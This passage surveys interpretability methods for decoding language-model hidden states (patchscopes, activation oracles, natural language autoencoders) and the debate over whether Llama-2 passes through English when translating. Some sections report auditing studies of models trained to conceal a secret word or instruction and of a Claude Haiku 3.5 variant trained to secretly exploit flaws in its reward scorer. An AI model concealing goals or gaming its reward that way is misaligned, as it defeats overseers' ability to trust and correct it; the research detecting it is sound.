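If a researcher replaces the final-layer state with one from a middle layer, the model applies only the final RMSNorm and the unembedding matrix to it, which is exactly the logit lens. The target prompt makes no difference because no attention block remains to draw information from it. If she inserts the state at an earlier layer, the remaining layers process it in the context of the target prompt, and their computation takes the place of a trained map.

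Ghandeharioun and colleagues first tested whether inserting hidden states from a model's middle layers into another prompt helps to read the model's next prediction. Their target prompt repeats a simple pattern, such as "cat → cat; 12 → 12; blue → blue", and ends with a placeholder. The pattern encourages the model to output whichever token the state represents. They inserted each state at the placeholder, in the same layer it came from, and checked whether the top token matched the model's real prediction on the original text.

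From layer 10 up, this method beat the logit lens and a trained linear map in Llama-2 13B, Vicuna 13B, Pythia 12B and GPT-J, an older 6B model from EleutherAI. The gain reached 98% in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers, all three methods did badly, though the trained map was slightly better. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call their map a tuned lens, but they fitted it to the final hidden state by least squares. Belrose and colleagues trained their tuned lens to match the final probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show how well the Belrose version would have done.

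The second test was about facts. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took GPT-J's hidden state at the last token of a name such as "United States", inserted it at the end of "The largest city in x", and looked for "New York City" in the output. They compared this with linear probes on 12 kinds of fact. The method did significantly better than the probes on six and significantly worse on one. These are five of the 12:

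| Fact | Probe | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| CEO of a company | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Food from a country | 5.1% | 63.8% |
| Constellation of a star | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| Category of an object | 65.6% | 54.8% |

The scoring favoured the patchscope, which counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens for at least one target layer, while the probe had only one guess. If each of GPT-J's 28 layers had an independent 3% chance of producing the answer by luck, at least one would do so 57% of the time. The attempts aren't independent, so this figure overstates the effect, but the effect can't be negligible. The probes also had little training data, since six of the 12 tasks had fewer than 40 examples.

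A more basic problem is that a correct answer may not have been in the inserted vector. The vector only has to identify the United States, because the remaining layers can recall its largest city. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that later layers can add information, and claim only that the answer can be decoded from the vector with the help of those layers. Nothing else from the source prompt can enter, which rules out one source of error. But like the tuned lens, the method can turn "France" into "Paris" before the original model has done so.

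A prompt that asks for a description instead of a fact shows how a model combines the tokens of a name. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", Vicuna 13B described the state at the last token as a country for the first three layers, as a royal title at layers 4 and 5, and as Diana herself at layer 6. This fits the evidence that Llama-2 7B assembles words from their pieces in its early layers. On 400 names, the descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers, then slowly less similar. Ghandeharioun and colleagues think the placeholder could cause the decline. When the vector is inserted at layer 8, later tokens can still attend to the original placeholder in layers 1 to 7, which may contaminate the description.

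States from late layers have a different problem. The patchscope usually lost to the probes there if it lost at all, probably because those states have shifted towards the next token and no longer present the name in a form that the new run can use. (Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used the framework to repair two-step reasoning errors in Vicuna.)

### Decoders trained to answer questions

A model that hasn't been trained to describe hidden states has never received a middle-layer vector in place of a word, so its descriptions depend on how well it handles unfamiliar input. LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the decoder to do this task. According to Barez and colleagues, each training example consists of hidden states, a question about them and the answer.

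The training answers come from instructions in the original prompt. For instance, a user might ask an assistant to build its next reply around a logical paradox in quantum mechanics. The researcher saves hidden states from one layer during the conversation, inserts them into a copy of the model, and asks the copy how the assistant engages the user. The target answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics. Another language model writes the conversations and the questions, so the dataset needs no human labels.

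Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a decoder that could handle many more kinds of question. They trained versions for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Claude Haiku 3.5. The input to such an oracle consists of a layer number, one placeholder for each hidden state, and a question in plain English. After the second layer, the software changes the state h at each placeholder to

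h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

where v is the hidden state to interpret. Dividing by |v| and multiplying by |h| gives the added vector the same length as the existing one. If h has length 5 and v has length 80, v shrinks to length 5 and only its direction counts. The same oracle can therefore accept states from different layers, or the difference between two states, without further adjustment.

The training set had about a million examples. Some came from LatentQA. Others were yes-or-no questions made from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. The rest gave the oracle between 1 and 20 consecutive hidden states and trained it to predict up to 20 tokens before or after them. Training the Llama version took 90 hours of computing time on H200 GPUs.

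Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of Gemma models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In the Llama-3.3-70B test, the prompt contained an extra instruction in base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model followed the instruction without revealing it, and the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The earlier methods used different pipelines for each task, some with several steps. The oracle needed only a question, although the researchers wrote two for each test and kept the better one.

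The oracles almost always answer, even when they have little information, because their training never rewarded them for expressing uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also finds faults in both the LatentQA data and the token-prediction task. It proposes better conversations, hidden states from several layers at once, text that the target model itself wrote, and a stronger injected signal. These changes only partly solve the problems. According to the paper, the largest gains will probably come from improving the token-prediction task, which needs no labels.

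### Rebuilding the vector from the text

LatentQA can only train on properties that someone already knows from the prompt. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need known properties, because its training scores each description by how well another model can rebuild the hidden state from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

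The method uses two modified copies of the target model. The first, the verbalizer, receives one hidden state in place of a token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and produces a vector. If the hidden state comes from layer 20, the reconstructor consists of the model's first 20 layers and a trained linear map. The two copies train together to reduce the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstructed one. The verbalizer trains by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same vector and learns to favour those that led to better reconstructions.

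The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean hidden state)

If hidden states have an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean and the rebuilt vectors have an average squared error of 0.15, the score is 0.70. Always guessing the mean would give a score of 0.

If the two copies start without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each hidden state. This alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6 to 0.8. A summary of the input is therefore enough for much of the score, and a good reconstruction doesn't show that a description covers anything the model worked out for itself.

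The reconstruction check catches descriptions that have nothing to do with the vector. If the verbalizer wrote "a recipe for bread" for the state at the end of "The capital of France is", the rebuilt vector would probably be far from the original. However, the two copies could have learned a private code, in which punctuation or word order carries information that people can't see. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

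The check is much weaker for individual claims. The descriptions often contain false statements about the text, such as quotations that don't appear in it. When the researchers removed one claim at a time, losing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more on average than losing a false one, but the results for single passages were noisy. False claims on the right topic also helped more than unrelated ones, which makes sense because a claim that names the wrong king of a Korean dynasty still identifies the topic as Korean history. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and those repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

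The reconstructor also lets researchers test a description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", and the description of its hidden state at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, along with related words. They rebuilt vectors from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's hidden state. About half the time, the model ended the poem with something other than "rabbit", most often "mouse" or "house". In a second experiment, they changed only "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often. This result is stronger evidence than the first because the edit didn't contain the word the model went on to produce.

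Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) announces trained versions for several open models. According to a comment on the Hacker News thread *Natural Language Autoencoders*, these include Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and two sizes of Gemma 3. The scores above come from Claude models, so they may not hold for the Llama version. Reading hidden states this way also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each one.

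### Whether the description comes from the hidden state

All of these decoders are language models with a great deal of knowledge about the world. If a decoder can detect from a hidden state that the text mentions France, it can add Paris, the euro and the Eiffel Tower from its own training. The description would be fluent and often correct, but it would reveal only the input text, which the researcher already has.

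In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these methods give researchers information from a model's internals that they couldn't get by prompting it. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and six kinds of fact from earlier evaluations of decoders, they compared Patchscopes and a LatentQA decoder with an ordinary copy of the model that saw only the original text and the question.

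They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the hidden states at layer 15, using 8.8 million passages. They then gave the reconstructed text to the ordinary copy. The figures are the share of questions answered correctly:

| Fact | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes | Original text only | Reconstructed text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 79% | 31% | 82% | 82% |
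| Country of a food | 45% | 21% | 58% | 59% |
| Athlete's position | 66% | 41% | 59% | 58% |
| Athlete's sport | 84% | 73% | 76% | 76% |
| Company behind a product | 67% | 32% | 67% | 68% |
| Constellation of a star | 41% | 28% | 43% | 42% |
| Average | 64% | 38% | 64% | 64% |

The ordinary copy did as well on average as the trained decoder, without access to hidden states. It did equally well with text reconstructed from the hidden states, so they contain enough of the input for a decoder to answer by recovering the text. A high score on these questions therefore can't show that the decoder does anything more, although these results don't prove that it works this way.

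The Patchscopes figures count an example as correct if any target layer gives the right answer. When Li and colleagues used only layer 15 as the source and the first layer as the target, the score for identifying an athlete's sport fell from 73% to 16%. They changed both the source and target settings, so the scoring rule may not account for the whole drop.

Li and colleagues tested whether decoders can report facts that only the target model has learned. They invented people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music and board game. They then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on these people's biographies, but did not train the decoder on them. In the first version of the dataset, the facts fitted stereotypes about the names. The LatentQA decoder got the country right 72% of the time, but the text-only model scored 36% from the names alone. When the researchers shuffled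 the facts so that names gave no clue, the decoder scored between 0% and 8% on the six attributes. Its answers matched the original stereotypes more often than the facts the target model had learned. In a third version with made-up names and attributes, both methods scored zero on every attribute.

In the reverse test, the decoder knew the made-up facts and the target model didn't. A faithful decoder should have found none of these facts, but the LatentQA decoder was right 12–45% of the time. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers could be guesses. The higher scores suggest that the decoder read the name from the hidden state and answered from its own knowledge.

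Li and colleagues recommend testing on facts that the target model learned in training and the decoder did not, for instance because the target's training data ends later, or on inputs for which the two models give different answers. Suppose the target would answer that a fictional person likes tennis, while the decoder would answer chess if given only the name. If the decoder answers "tennis" when it receives the target's hidden state, the answer probably comes from that state. Such differences would be easier to find with a decoder from another model family, but decoding across families currently works badly. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral, a model from the company Mistral, to decode Llama's hidden states, it scored at most 20% on any of the six kinds of fact.

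### The replies so far

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 invented people and shuffled facts. They trained each target model on the facts after training its oracle. On Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen and Gemma, accuracy was about 5% for an untrained decoder and about 14% for the full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy reached 35%. The facts never appeared in the input text, so the oracles seem to recover at least a little information stored only in the target model.

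They also question whether low scores show a failure of the decoder. Their target models answered more than 80% of open questions about the invented people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so the facts may not be firmly represented in the hidden states. A model given only "My name is Maria Silva" may also not retrieve her favourite food, because nothing in the prompt calls for it. Then the hidden state wouldn't contain the answer, and a faithful decoder should fail. Li and colleagues' own results fit this, since a linear probe on the hidden states for made-up people reached only 18–38%.

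The secret-word result is harder to explain by text recovery, because the word was never in the prompt. The Llama test is weaker evidence because its secret instruction was in the prompt, and a decoder could in principle have recovered the base64 text and translated it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* also argues that text recovery makes oracles hard to evaluate. Part of an oracle's training may encourage text recovery, since the oracle learns to predict the tokens before a hidden state.

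Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their verbalizer can't simply copy the input, because its descriptions are shorter than the passages it trained on. It does sometimes quote sentences from the text. They also argue that an unprompted description is better evidence than an answer to a question. If a researcher asks an oracle whether the model represents the user as Russian, the question suggests an answer. When they trained their own oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by ten percentage points. In one case, their autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before Claude unexpectedly switched to it in reply to an English prompt. The descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

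Their largest test leaves the objection partly unanswered. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on fabricated documents about flaws in the system that scores its answers, and then trained it to exploit those flaws secretly. AI agents that could use the autoencoder found this hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without it. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it had learned about the fabricated documents too. It could therefore have mentioned the flaws from its own weights, even if the target model wasn't representing them in the hidden state being read. That may not matter to an auditor, since the knowledge was in the model under investigation.

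## Whether Llama-2 passes through English on the way to other languages

When Llama-2 7B translates the French word "fleur" into Chinese, its last layer correctly ranks "花" first, but in the middle layers the logit lens shows the English word "flower". Wendler and colleagues reported this effect in 2024, and researchers still disagree about what it means. The model may be translating into English first, it may represent the idea of a flower in a form that happens to lie near English words, or the lens may be better at finding English.

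### The French-to-Chinese experiment

About 90% of Llama 2's training text was English and only 0.13% was Chinese. But 0.13% of two trillion tokens is still 2.6 billion, enough for the model to translate simple words.

Each French-to-Chinese prompt gives four French words with their translations, in lines such as Français: "neige" - 中文: "雪" (中文 means "Chinese"). A fifth line gives "fleur" and stops at the opening quotation mark of the translation, so the next token should be "花". Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to the hidden state at this last position after every layer and recorded the probabilities of "花" and "flower".

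They searched Llama 2's vocabulary for Chinese words that are a single token and whose English translation is also a single token, so that each word would have one probability. They found 139, mostly nouns. They also tested 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, leaving out any that began with the same token as the English translation.

The study had three tasks:

- In the translation task, the model translated a word into Chinese from French, German or Russian (353 prompts).
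- In the repetition task, it copied a Chinese word (139 prompts).
- In the cloze task, it filled a gap in a Chinese sentence, such as one about something people give as a gift and find in gardens (139 prompts).

Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the model's final prediction, here "花". It could therefore learn to turn an English intermediate state into Chinese and hide the effect they were looking for.

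The 7B, 13B and 70B models gave similar results on translation and cloze. Neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. English then rose sharply around the middle and declined, while Chinese grew slowly and shot up in the last five layers or so. For translation in the 70B model, Wendler and colleagues describe three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the lens's prediction | Leading language | Token energy |
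|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | None | About 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | About 20% |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese | Rises to about 30% |

A uniform distribution over 32,000 tokens has about 15 bits of entropy, so the lens's distribution is nearly uniform in the first phase. An entropy of 1–2 bits corresponds to two to four equally likely tokens.

On the repetition task, Chinese rose together with English. In most of the other languages English still rose first, although the model only had to copy a word from the prompt.

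### Token energy

A probability from the lens doesn't show how much of the hidden state lies along the directions the output step reads. To measure this, Wendler and colleagues define the token energy E of a hidden state h:

E(h)² = [average of cos²(h, u(t)) over all tokens t] / [average of cos²(u(s), u(t)) over all pairs of tokens s, t]

The numerator measures how closely the hidden state lines up with the unembedding rows, and the denominator measures how closely those rows line up with one another, so a typical row scores around 100%. A score of 20% means that the hidden state lines up with the rows 20% as closely as a typical row does, not that 20% of the state lies along them.

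If the rows pointed evenly in all directions, every hidden state would score 100%, but in Llama-2 70B the rows are uneven. A quarter of the principal components (perpendicular directions ordered by how much the rows vary along them) account for half of the rows' variance, which leaves many directions that only weakly affect the output.

In the earlier four-coordinate example, no token row uses the fourth coordinate. The state (1, 3, 1, 16) has a token energy of 20%. Reducing the last coordinate to 10 raises the token energy to 31%, and "France" remains the top word. Token energy could rise in the 70B model for the same reason, if the last layers remove information that doesn't help predict the next token. Wendler and colleagues explain the rise this way, but the last layers could also raise token energy by writing more along the token rows.

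### Three explanations

Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's middle layers work in a "concept space" that the languages share. They prefer this to the simplest explanation, which is that the model finds the English word and then translates it. In their account, a concept vector lies near all the words that can express the concept, but nearest to the English one because the model was trained on so much English. English is then a pivot only in the sense that the shared concepts are biased towards it.

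They base this partly on the low token energy in the middle layers. If most of a hidden state points away from the token rows, it has room for context, the target language and a concept that is more than an English word. But low token energy doesn't rule out translation through English, because the word "flower" could make up a small part of the state and still be the part that later layers use.

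A third possibility is that the apparent English comes from the method. If a concept vector gives "flower" a logit only 3 higher than "花", the lens makes "flower" about 20 times as probable as "花". A small bias towards English and a complete English translation could look similar on a plot of these probabilities.

The tokenizer could also contribute. On the repetition task, the early rise of English was weakest for Chinese, where every test word had its own token, compared with 13% of the Russian words, 43% of the German and 55% of the French. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model goes through the English-leaning part of the space when a language's words lack their own tokens.

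The tokenizer can't explain everything, though, since English also came first on the translation and cloze tasks with the single-token Chinese words. A fixed preference for English tokens can't fully explain the results either, because it would favour English words in general, whereas the lens produced "flower", the right concept. The dispute is therefore much more about the language of the readout than about its meaning.

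### A concept averaged over several languages

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested the shared-concept idea by patching, which doesn't depend on the unembedding matrix fitting the middle layers. They ran Llama-2 7B on 200 pairs of prompts, such as one asking for "book" to be translated from German into Italian and another asking for "lemon" to be translated from French into Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the Italian prompt into the Chinese prompt, one layer at a time.

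| Layer of the patch | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

The last position thus holds the output language by about layer 12, several layers before it holds the concept. When the lens shows English there, the state probably already contains the instruction to write in Chinese, which the lens doesn't display. This is consistent with a shared concept space, but a model that translates through English would also need to store the target language.

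Dumas and colleagues asked whether the model represents a concept separately for each language. They collected hidden states for the same concept from five prompts, with the input word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and a different output language in each. They then averaged these states and used the average to replace the hidden state at the word to be translated in a French-to-Chinese prompt, at a chosen layer and all later ones.

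Llama-2 7B gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability when the state was averaged across language pairs than when it came from a single prompt. If each language stored the concept differently, this averaging should have blurred it. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the improvement doesn't come from averaging alone. The result also held for Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model built for 23 languages.

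Dumas and colleagues also inserted the averaged states into a prompt that asked for definitions instead of translations. The model's definitions were slightly closer to dictionary definitions than those it wrote from a state in one language.

This is strong evidence that the model can use a representation common to several languages, at least for simple concepts. It doesn't show that the representation is neutral, because if "Buch", "boek" and "libro" all led to something close to the English "book", their average would work just as well. The experiment counts against separate concepts for each language, but it doesn't rule out translation through English or a concept space that leans toward English.

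### English in open-ended text

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that the process is more English-centred. They studied whole sentences instead of single words, in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They tested Llama-3.1-70B, Google's Gemma-2-27B, Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B and Aya-23-35B.

As Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the logit lens showed English words for water, lake and sun before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". Small grammatical words such as "du" and "le" did not appear in English first. To see how common this was, Schut and colleagues had each model write 720 sentences and used GPT-4o to check whether an English equivalent of each word appeared among the tokens the lens decoded. In Mandarin, an equivalent appeared for 71% of Gemma's words, 69% of Mixtral's, 55% of Llama's and 41% of Aya's. Nouns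 and verbs usually had the highest rates.

An English equivalent could count towards these percentages even if it appeared only briefly, and some words, such as "water", are spelled the same in English and Dutch. The instructions to GPT-4o also allowed loose matches, with one worked example accepting "how" as a close synonym of the Dutch "waarop", which means "on which". Schut and colleagues checked 100 of the judgements by hand, but the percentages still don't show that the model needed the English word.

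Schut and colleagues give more direct evidence from an experiment with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to the hidden states to change the output. To steer towards love, for example, researchers can subtract the average state for sentences about hate from the average for sentences about love. Schut and colleagues built such vectors from sentences in different languages and tested whether each made the model use the target word without repeating itself. Vectors from English generally worked best, even when the output was in another language. They argue that in a truly universal space, vectors from every language should work equally well.

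This evidence favours an English-centred space over a neutral one, but it is weaker against a shared space that leans towards English, because English vectors should work well there too. The English vectors may also be less noisy estimates, because the models are better at English and the Llama tokenizer splits the test words into fewer tokens in English (1.39 on average) than in Mandarin (1.80) or the other languages (more than 2).

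Other results in the study support the idea that languages share representations. Steering vectors for the same topic in different languages had a cosine of about 0.8, so about 64% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. Schut and colleagues also blended the hidden states for "the capital of Canada" in two languages. The model's accuracy generally stayed between its scores in the two languages. Blending mainly changed the language of the answer, with a bias toward English.

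Schut and colleagues explicitly disagree with the claim by Wendler, Dumas and their colleagues that concepts are universal. But Wendler and colleagues had already described the concept space as closer to English, so they disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. To reconcile the results, Schut and colleagues suggest that a model may encode a shared concept without using it to generate text, or that choosing one correct token may work differently from generating text freely.

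### Changing the training mix

If English shows up because it dominates the training text, a different language should show up when that language dominates instead. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with the logit lens on word translation in 13 languages. For English-to-Chinese prompts, English led in Llama 3.1-8B until the last layers. In Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version of Llama 2 with further training on Chinese, Chinese led through most of the model even though the input was English.

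Aya-23-8B showed more languages in its later layers, including Japanese, which was neither the input nor the output language. English was still the strongest, but the input word was English, so this example can't show that Aya uses English as a pivot.

The Chinese-LLaMA result is good evidence that nothing about the Llama architecture favours English. It doesn't isolate the effect of the training text, because the developers also added 20,000 tokens to the vocabulary. Either change could make Chinese easier to detect with the lens.

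Ozaki, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) asked in *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* whether a model needs one stable internal language to do well. They tested Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and the Japanese model LLM-jp-3, but no Llama model. They put long passages in Japanese, Chinese or English before a question and used the logit lens to measure how steadily each model kept to one language across its layers. They expected accuracy to fall as the internal language became less steady.

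On questions about culture and geography, that happened clearly in some settings. For English questions after English passages, the correlation was −0.97 for LLM-jp-3 but +0.98 for Gemma 3. Each correlation was calculated from only five data points, and the added passages grew longer from one point to the next, so length alone could have affected accuracy. The study gives little reason to think a steady latent language is necessary.

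### Three probes on the same hidden states

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested the method itself by applying the logit lens, the tuned lens and a Gaussian mixture model to the same hidden states. The mixture model describes the hidden states from each language as a cloud of points and estimates which cloud a new state belongs to. It doesn't use the vocabulary. The study covered up to 12 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Aya-23, OLMo-2 and Apertus, a more multilingual model.

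Their controlled tests reproduced the earlier finding. When neither the input nor the output language was English, the logit lens still often gave English words a fairly high probability in Llama-2 7B. The effect was weaker in Aya-23-8B and weaker still in Apertus-8B.

The probes gave different results on open-ended exam questions in ten languages other than English. Bayazit and colleagues decoded short continuations from the middle layers and used a separate classifier to identify the language of each. The plain logit lens showed much more English than it had in the controlled tests. The tuned lens's output shifted towards the language of the question, as Wendler and colleagues had feared. The cloud method also showed more of the question's language and less English, and in Llama-3.1 the gap was especially wide between 50% and 75% of the model's depth.

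Bayazit and colleagues compared saved versions of OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B from different points in training and found that the cloud method and the decoding method rarely identified the same language at any stage. Instruction tuning made little difference to the amount of English.

This is the best evidence that the choice of probe affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the logit lens is wrong. The researchers fitted the clouds to text in each language, so a state that keeps some trace of a French prompt tends to land in the French cloud. The same state could also contain a concept that lies near an English word, in which case both probes would be right about different parts of it. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge they have no known right answer to score the probes against, and they ran no interventions.

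### When language and content become available

Qian and Scherrer (2026) also used patching in *Language Defaults Before Content*, but with full sentences. They worked mainly on Gemma 3 4B and repeated the tests on Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the hidden state at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time.

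To separate language from content, they also used donor states from successful translations of unrelated sentences. At layer 16 of Gemma, both kinds of donor switched the output to English. Patching at that layer raised the output's overlap with the correct English translation by about 28.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with only about 8 points at layer 15. Whether the donor came from the same sentence made no measurable difference. The state at layer 16 therefore pushed the output towards English but supplied nothing specific to the sentence.

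The content of the state began to affect accuracy at layer 17. On multiple-choice reading questions, accuracy with a state from the same question in a language the model handled well rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With states from other questions, accuracy stayed around 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

| Layer where the patch first has an effect | Gemma 3 4B (34 layers) | Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
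|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content of the sentence | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Choice between closely related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |

The order is the same in all three models, but less clear-cut in Llama. Its switch to English built up gradually over layers 10 to 13, and donors from the right sentence already had a small advantage at layer 13.

Qian and Scherrer conclude that the models first set English as a default and settle on the real target language later. However, the donor hidden states that switched the output to English came from prompts that asked for English. The experiment therefore shows that a request for English takes effect early when copied into another run, but not that a model translating from French to Chinese passes through the same state.

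The late stage is also less certain than it appears in the table. The evidence for it comes from two pairs of closely related languages, Norwegian Nynorsk with Swedish and Ukrainian with Russian, and in Gemma the patch switched the language in at most 12% of cases for the first pair and 8% for the second. In the earlier patching experiment by Dumas and colleagues, Llama-2 7B adopted Italian at layer 12, before it adopted the concept. The language may therefore be set late only when the two languages are hard to tell apart. Dumas and colleagues also cite work by Fierro and colleagues, which found that content came before language when models recalled facts instead of translating.

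Still, the separation of language from content suggests how "flower" could appear without a translation step. Suppose the middle state contains a component for English, which adds 3 to the logit of every English word, and a component for the concept of a flower, which adds 5 to the logits of both "flower" and "花". "Flower" then has the highest logit because it gets both increases. The visualisation by Wendler and colleagues fits this, since the middle states of Llama-2 70B gave high probability to English words as a group as well as to the correct English word.

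The patching results make separate concept stores for each language unlikely, and the steering results make a fully neutral space unlikely. The remaining explanations are that the model translates through English or that it uses shared concepts that lean towards English. A researcher could test these by removing only the part of the middle-layer state that favours "flower" over "花". The model should have trouble producing "花" if it translates an English word, but should still mostly be able to produce it if the lean towards English is a by-product of training.

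## Testing whether the model uses the words a lens shows

Even if the logit lens correctly decodes "flower" from the middle layers of Llama-2 7B, the model may not need that word to produce "花". The directions for different words and features overlap, so a block can raise the score for "flower" as a side effect of writing something else, and later blocks may never read what it wrote. The model may also hold the same information at two token positions and compute its answer from only one of them.

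In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 Spanish passages that never named the language. The J-lens showed "Spanish" about as often when Claude continued the passage as when it answered a question about the language. The researchers then replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one at the tokens of the question. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Over eight passages, the answers to questions about the language almost always switched, while the continuations hardly changed. The lens alone couldn't have shown which task depended on the "Spanish" direction.

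### Four ways to change a hidden state

A causal test changes the hidden state during a run and checks whether the output changes as the decoded word predicts. Most such tests use the direction v that a lens assigns to a token at a given layer. For the logit lens, v is the token's unembedding row u. For the J-lens it is J(l)ᵀu, the change at layer l that raises the token's score most on average. With v scaled to length one, the main operations are:

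| Operation | New hidden state |
|---|---|
| Add a word | h′ = h + α·\|h\|·v |
| Remove a word | h′ = h − (h · v)·v |
| Swap word s for word t | h′ = h + (c(s) − c(t))·(v(t) − v(s)) |
| Copy from another run | h′ = hidden state at the same layer in the other run |

Here α is the size of the addition as a fraction of the state's length. The numbers c(s) and c(t) are the amounts of the two directions in the state, after allowing for their overlap. Copying, which is ordinary patching, replaces the whole state at that position, so it can show that the state matters but not which part of it does.

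Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0) and the direction for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. A state with three units of "spider" and one of "ant" is (3.6, 0.8), leaving out everything perpendicular to both. Its dot product with "ant" is 2.8, although it contains only one unit of "ant". The swap solves for the two amounts, 3 and 1, and exchanges them, which gives (2.8, 2.4). Removing the state's whole component along "spider" would leave (0, 0.8) and reduce the dot product with "ant" from 2.8 to 0.64, so removing one word can also remove most of the dot product with a related word.

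Any large change to a hidden state can disrupt the answer, so researchers repeat the test with a random direction of the same length. In Kaplan and colleagues' test on capital cities, even random removals lowered accuracy. A random direction is still a lenient control because, in 4,096 dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to nearly everything the later layers use. The direction for another word of the same kind, such as "Italy" in a test of "Spain", is a stricter control.

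### Swaps and removals in Claude

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, it answered 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, picking each replacement at random from the same category. The top prediction became the answer implied by the replacement 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

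The swap could also have worked because the "spider" direction overlapped with the one for "8", and "ant" with "6". In that case it would have changed the answer directly, without Claude looking up how many legs an ant has. To check, the researchers swapped either the middle step ("spider" to "ant") or the answer ("8" to "6") in different ranges of layers. If overlap explained the effect, both swaps should have worked at the same depth. The middle-step swap took effect about 17 percent earlier, which is good evidence that Claude used "spider" before it had the answer.

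In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Sonnet 4.5 chose soccer, but after a swap it said it had thought of rugby. To see whether the J-lens directions had a special role, they also built a vector for each concept without the lens. They took the hidden state just before Claude's reply to "Tell me about" the concept and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a part that 16 J-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part had only 6–7% of the variance.

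| Vector used for the swap | New item reached the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% |
| Lens-readable part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

All the changes had the same size, so size doesn't explain why the remainder had so little effect. Even the 5% seems to have come through the lens-readable part. When the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, the effect of the remainder fell to zero.

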